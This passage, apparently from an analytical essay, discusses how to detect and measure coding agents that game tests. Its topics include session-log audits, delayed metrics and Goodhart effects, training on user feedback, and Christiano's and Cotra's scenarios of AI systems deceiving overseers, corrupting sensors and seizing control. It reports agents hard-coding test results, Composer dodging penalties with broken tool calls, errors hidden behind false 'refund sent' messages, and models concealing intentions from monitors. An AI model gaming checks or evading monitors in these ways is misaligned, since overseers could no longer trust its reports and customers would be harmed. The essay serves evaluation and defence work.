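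The audit needs so much less data because it counts gamed changes directly. It can also find gamed changes that work, if the reviewers have the session log as well as the code.

The interval accounts only for chance, not for reviewers' mistakes. Because gaming is rare, even a low error rate can make most accusations false. If reviewers miss two of the ten gamed changes and wrongly flag 2% of the 490 honest ones, they will report about 18 cases, about 10 of them false. A second reviewer could argue the agent's side in every flagged case, much as a second model did in Transluce's study. The company could also check a sample of the unflagged changes to estimate how many gamed ones the reviewers missed.

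An audit doesn't measure harm, so the company still has to record what happens to the changes later. Of ten gamed changes, one might crash the checkout page while nobody ever notices the other nine.

### From the failure back to the session

If the company keeps its session logs, it can connect the two kinds of evidence. When a developer repairs the refunds, the company can trace the repair to pull request 412, and then to the session that produced the pull request. Someone can then compare what the agent claimed with what it did.

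| What the session log shows | What the agent claimed | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| It hard-coded 18 euros after the test failed | The refunds are fixed and the tests pass | Gamed |
| It repaired the calculation and ran the unaltered tests, which didn't cover two discount codes | The refunds are fixed and the tests pass | Ordinary bug |
| It left one test failing | One refund test still fails | Unfinished, but honestly reported |
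| No log exists | The refunds are fixed and the tests pass | Unknown |

Only the log and the claim separate these cases, because the project's history could look the same in all four.

The company will not be able to trace every failure this far. Suppose it identifies the right change for 60% of failures, 80% of those changes have a correct authorship mark, and the logs survive for 70% of the marked ones. It can then trace about a third of its failures to a session. It also has to keep the logs longer than faults stay hidden. If it deletes them after 30 days, it won't be able to explain refunds that the accountant questions after two months.

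Checking only the failures would also give a misleading picture of gaming. In the example with 195,000 merges by agents, 3,900 changes are gamed, and developers revert about 105 of those along with about 516 honest changes. An investigator who reads the logs behind all 621 reverts will find that about 17% involve gaming, but will miss the other 3,795 or so gamed changes.

A study of whether later measures catch gaming should therefore start with the merged changes, before anyone knows which will fail. Reviewers would read the logs and claims for a random sample and label each change as gamed or not. Other researchers, who don't know the labels, would then follow the changes for at least 90 days and record reverts, follow-up fixes, reopened bugs and incidents. The two groups should be separate because a reviewer who knows that the refunds failed may judge the agent's claims more harshly.

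The main result would be the share of gamed changes that each measure counts as failures, compared with the share for ungamed changes of similar difficulty in the same projects. Matching for difficulty is necessary because hard tasks may lead to both more gaming and more unintentional bugs.

If 2% of changes are gamed, the reviewers would need to read about 5,000 logs to find 100 gamed changes. An AI judge could reduce the work by picking out suspicious sessions, as long as the reviewers also read a random sample of the others and weighted the results accordingly. The reviewers could start with public logs such as those in SWE-chat, but these may contain too few merged changes that were gamed.

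If the study included 100 gamed changes and developers reverted five of them within 90 days, the estimated revert rate would be 5%, with a confidence interval of about 2% to 11%. That would be precise enough to show that reverts miss most gamed work, but not to rank the agents.

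## What happens when the delayed measures become targets?

Developers in such a study would have no reason to care how many reverts the researchers counted. That would change if their manager promised a bonus for fewer reverts, or if a tool maker trained its agent to avoid them. According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, because people start trying to improve the number instead of what it stands for.

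*Evaluation of software impact designed for biomedical research* (2023) gives the h-index as an example of a measure that became a target. A researcher has an h-index of 20 if 20 of their papers have at least 20 citations each. As the index grew popular, the numbers of co-authors and citations per paper rose, and researchers cited themselves more. These changes can all raise the index even if the research is no better.

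In the guide that defines DORA's metrics, Harvey lists "setting metrics as a goal" as the first pitfall. If a company orders every application to deploy several times a day by the end of the year, teams become more likely to game the metrics. Harvey also advises teams to improve on their own past results instead of competing with other teams.

### Better numbers from the same work

No published study appears to document teams manipulating the delayed measures in the ways below. The table is reasoning from how each measure works.

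| Measure | A way to lower it without better work | Where the failure could still show up |
|---|---|---|
| Revert rate | Repair bad changes with new ones instead of undoing them | Follow-up fixes |
| Follow-up fix rate | Label the repair as an improvement, or hide it in a larger change | Corrective churn, if someone reads the code and ignores the label |
| Reopened bug rate | Open a new ticket for the old bug | The number of new bug reports |
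| Change fail rate | Leave the fault until the next scheduled release, or add harmless deployments | Customer complaints, the plain number of failures |
| Deployment rework rate | Schedule a release every day, so that no repair is unplanned | Incident count |
| Incident count | Log an outage as maintenance | Monitoring data |

Some of these tricks only change a label, but others hurt customers. If the shop protects its change fail rate by leaving the refund error unfixed until next week's release, it pays out wrong amounts for another week.

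Adding harmless deployments lowers the change failure rate by raising its denominator. Suppose a team deploys 50 times a month and five deployments fail, a rate of 10%. If it adds 50 deployments that each correct a line of help text, the rate falls to 5%, but customers still experience five failures.

Splitting real deployments is harder to condemn because it makes each bad change easier to find and undo, which is why Harvey recommends small changes. Deploying ten changes separately instead of together still lowers the change fail rate, even if just as many changes are bad.

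*EngThrive* (2026) describes a case in which gaming an engineering metric had lasting benefits. One organisation wanted new employees to submit their first pull request sooner, so it gave them trivial ones to submit on their first day. This presumably helped because a new developer can't submit even a trivial change until their accounts and tools work. *EngThrive* concludes that companies should choose metrics that people can game only by doing something useful. The revert rate is not such a metric, since the easiest way to lower it is to stop reverting changes.

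A team can also pick the comparison that flatters it. A seller of coding agents could quote Rahman and colleagues' figures for wandb/weave, where later commits modified 17.2% of the supervised agents' lines and 93.2% of people's. A sceptic could quote their figures for lyqht/mini-qr, where later commits modified 73.3% of the agents' lines and 1.3% of people's, though the agents had written only 30 lines there.

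### Training on what users keep

Tool makers already train models on how users respond to the code the models write. They use reinforcement learning, which scores a model's actions with a number called a reward and adjusts the model to make high-reward actions more likely.

The quickest signal is whether a user accepts a suggestion. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how Cursor trained the model that suggests a developer's next edit. In their simplified version, the model earns 0.75 if the user accepts a suggestion, −0.25 if the user rejects it, and 0 if it suggests nothing. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for making a suggestion is:

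0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore does best by suggesting code only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If users typed as much as before, they accepted about the same number of suggestions (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and saw fewer unwanted ones.

Cursor later applied a similar method to Composer, its model for coding agents. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani et al., 2026) describes a cycle of about five hours. Cursor collects users' responses to the current version, converts them into rewards, updates the model, tests it for regressions and releases it. In a live comparison, the agent's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies.

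Training also taught Composer two ways to avoid bad rewards:

- **Broken tool calls.** Composer has to call tools to read files or run commands. Cursor originally threw away examples with invalid calls, so Composer learned to make a broken call on tasks where it was likely to fail. Cursor now counts those calls as failures.
- **Clarifying questions.** Part of the reward depended on Composer's edits, and code it didn't write couldn't earn a penalty. It learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits, and the share of responses with edits fell sharply. Cursor noticed this in its monitoring and changed the reward.

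In both cases, Composer kept likely failures out of the record without getting better at the task. An agent rewarded for a low revert rate could do the same by avoiding difficult bugs.

The Qwen Team, which develops Alibaba's language models, used replies from users as training data. For *The Verification Horizon* (2026), the team collected 125,528 sessions between the company's senior engineers and a coding assistant. A language model labelled each reply as positive, neutral or negative. "No, revert it" is clearly negative, and so is a user's second attempt to explain the same request. Excluding opening requests, 76.6% of replies were neutral, 20.0% negative and 3.5% positive.

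The team then trained a model to produce more of the kind of work users had approved and less of the kind they had rejected. It solved 59.8% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug fixes, compared with 54.2% for a model trained on the same sessions without the labels. On an internal benchmark, the score rose from 14.8% to 28.1%. Discarding the rejected work made results worse, apparently because that work still contained useful examples of code.

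These signals come much sooner than most reverts. Composer usually gets feedback within an hour, and Jackson and colleagues don't say how long an edit had to stay in the codebase to count. The hard-coded refund would probably still be there after an hour. In the Qwen Team's data, a user who accepted it and moved on to the next request would count as having implicitly approved it.

A company can also use outcomes to choose between models without training on those outcomes. *Evolving GitHub Copilot's next edit suggestions through custom model training* reports that GitHub trains dozens of candidate models a month and tests them offline, with its own staff and in live experiments. Choosing the best of a few dozen candidates probably optimizes a measure less strongly than training on it does, but a candidate could still win because its failures are harder to see.

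### What a reward for clean records could favour

No tool maker appears to have published results from training on reverts or incidents that happened months later, so the argument below uses assumed numbers.

Suppose an agent earns 1 point for each merged change and loses 5 if, within 90 days, someone reverts the change or traces an incident to it. If the probability of this penalty is *q*, the expected reward is 1 − 5*q*. Now suppose a shop's refund page crashes whenever the payment provider rejects a refund. The agent can write code that retries the refund and warns the customer if it fails again. The new code might break, so *q* is 10% and the expected reward is 0.5. Or the agent can hide the error and show "refund sent". Nothing crashes, so *q* is 2% and the expected reward is 0.9.

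A harsher penalty doesn't help. If the agent loses 50 points instead of 5, the expected reward is −4 for the real repair and 0 for the hidden error. As long as people record a failure less often for the hidden error than for the real repair, no penalty makes the real repair the better choice. A longer wait can help. Suppose the accountant often finds the missing refunds within a year, so that *q* rises to 40% for the hidden error and 12% for the real repair. With the original penalty, the expected reward is then −1 for the hidden error and 0.4 for the real repair.

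The same reward could favour unnecessary features, because code that nobody uses never fails in front of a customer. It could also favour changes that are hard to undo. If the agent spreads a refund fix across twelve files and alters the database, developers will probably repair any fault instead of reverting the change. Deleting tests could also raise the reward, since a later fault would count against a different change. The agent would not have to plan any of this, because training would strengthen whichever habits had led to fewer recorded failures.

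Long delays also make training difficult. Jackson and colleagues want their data to come from the same version of the model that they are updating, because older data makes training harder and increases the risk of over-optimising a behaviour. If Cursor released a new version every five hours and waited 90 days for outcomes, the model would have changed up to 432 times before the results came in. One participant in the Alignment Forum discussion *Some thoughts on risks from narrow non-agentic AI* argues that developers are more likely to train models on tasks with quick feedback and rely on the skills carrying over to slower tasks.

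### Does waiting for outcomes make deception harder?

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, explored this question in a fictional scenario, *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021). People in the story no longer understand what AI systems do in factories and financial markets, so they judge the systems by results. Early failures include an AI adviser that puts a client's money into a Ponzi scheme and a factory that colludes with its auditors to report an excellent quarter with no real revenue.

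People respond with delayed penalties, giving the systems a large negative reward if an investment turns out to be a fraud or someone later corrects an audit. This works for a while. The systems learn that a good early report is only a clue to the real goal, which includes making sure that "nothing looks fishy next year". People add more sensors and audit the auditors.

An AI system can ensure that nothing looks suspicious next year by behaving well or by controlling what people will see then. As long as people understand the world around them, behaving well is easier. As the machinery grows more complicated, AI systems also build and run the sensors, and people can check one system only by asking another. Eventually the AI systems disable or corrupt the sensors, and people lose control while the reports still look perfect.

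Christiano doesn't present this as the most likely future. Compared with what Christiano expects, alignment in the story is harder, society is more competent and the outcome is worse, each at roughly the 10th to 20th percentile. The story would be much less frightening if change were slower, because people would have more time to solve the problem.

Ajeya Cotra (2022), in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, makes a related argument about a hypothetical model called Alex, which learns from human feedback on many kinds of tasks and understands how its trainers assign rewards. Since the trainers sometimes misjudge its work, Alex can earn more reward by looking good than by being honest. Cotra calls this "playing the training game". For example, Alex might make a supply chain noticeably more efficient from day to day but more vulnerable to rare, expensive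 shortages.

When the trainers discover a deception, they can later replace the original reward with a large penalty. In the essay's *Appendices*, Cotra argues that this leads Alex to maximise its final reward, after all corrections, instead of the first one. It avoids deceptions that people might discover later, but not those they probably never will. Cotra therefore expects that penalising failed attempts to take control would make Alex more patient, and a successful takeover would put it beyond any later penalty.

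This argument depends on Cotra's stated assumptions, including that the company races ahead and takes only basic precautions. Some researchers object that honesty may be simpler for a model to learn than deception, or that a model may develop an aversion to cheating early in training. Cotra finds these objections unpersuasive because honest behaviour would keep getting less reward.

Both essays concern far more powerful systems than an agent that fixes refunds, and neither reports experiments. But the delayed penalties have the same weakness as the reward in the refund example. They discourage failures that people eventually trace, so a growing share of the remaining failures are untraceable. Whether that is an improvement depends on how many failures go unnoticed, which is very few if the accountant checks every refund within a year.

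An alternative is to stop rewarding later outcomes. *MONA* (2025) proposes training an agent only on the immediate result of each step, plus an overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be later. Such an agent gains nothing from a scheme that would be rewarded only several steps later, unless the overseer approves of each step. It can still fool the overseer in a single step, though *MONA* argues that this is easier to address. Cotra lists a similar idea, in which evaluators reward honest procedures instead of good results. For the refund bug, a reviewer would reward the agent for repairing the calculation and running the full tests, even if the change later had to be undone.

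### Why real outcomes are harder to fake

A coding agent can hard-code the answer to a test it can read, but it can't know in advance what thousands of the shop's customers will order and return. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor's Federico Cassano explains that models can sometimes tell when they are in an artificial training environment. Orders and returns from real customers don't give them that clue.

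Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with when real people judge the results. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, and no evidence from outside the benchmark reveals the cheating. Real users complain, which gives the company something to investigate. But this works only if users notice the problem.

Having several observers also helps. If the customer, the accountant, the on-call engineer and the customer service team each have an independent 30% chance of noticing a fault, the chance that all four miss it is 0.7⁴, or about 24%. A hidden error weakens this protection because it can mislead several of them at once. If the page, the log and the accounts all show "refund sent", only the customer has information that contradicts them.

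A measure is most trustworthy when developers don't train models to score well on it. Rogero reviews evidence that when developers reward a model for satisfying a monitor that reads its written reasoning, the model can learn to hide its intentions and keep cheating. Delayed measures could lose their value in the same way if developers train agents on them.

The Qwen Team's results show both the appeal and the risk of training against a monitor. The team used a monitor to detect shortcuts, such as finding the original fix online, and penalised them in training. Across three benchmarks, the share of tasks that the model passed with a detected shortcut fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, while the share it passed without one rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. But the team used the same monitor to measure the improvement, so shortcuts that the monitor missed would count as legitimate passes. The team had to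 keep adding new patterns as the model found new shortcuts. A measure that was not used in training, such as how the code performed in production, would be a better check.

A tool maker could train on quick signals and use reverts, follow-up fixes and incidents only to evaluate the result. Some pressure on these delayed measures would remain, because a company that replaces its agent whenever the revert rate rises is still selecting for fewer reverts. That pressure is much weaker than training, though, since the company might switch agents only twice a year.

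Comparing several measures makes manipulation easier to spot. Harvey recommends choosing metrics that trade off against each other, and *How AI Changes DevOps Performance* (2026) points out that the rework rate can capture defects that cause no immediate deployment failure. If a team's reverts fall from ten a month to three while its follow-up fixes rise from 20 to 27, the team has probably only switched from reverting bad changes to patching them. The comparison fails when one trick lowers every number, as hiding a payment error can. The shop then has to look for the error directly, for example by checking a random sample of refunds against the payment provider's records.
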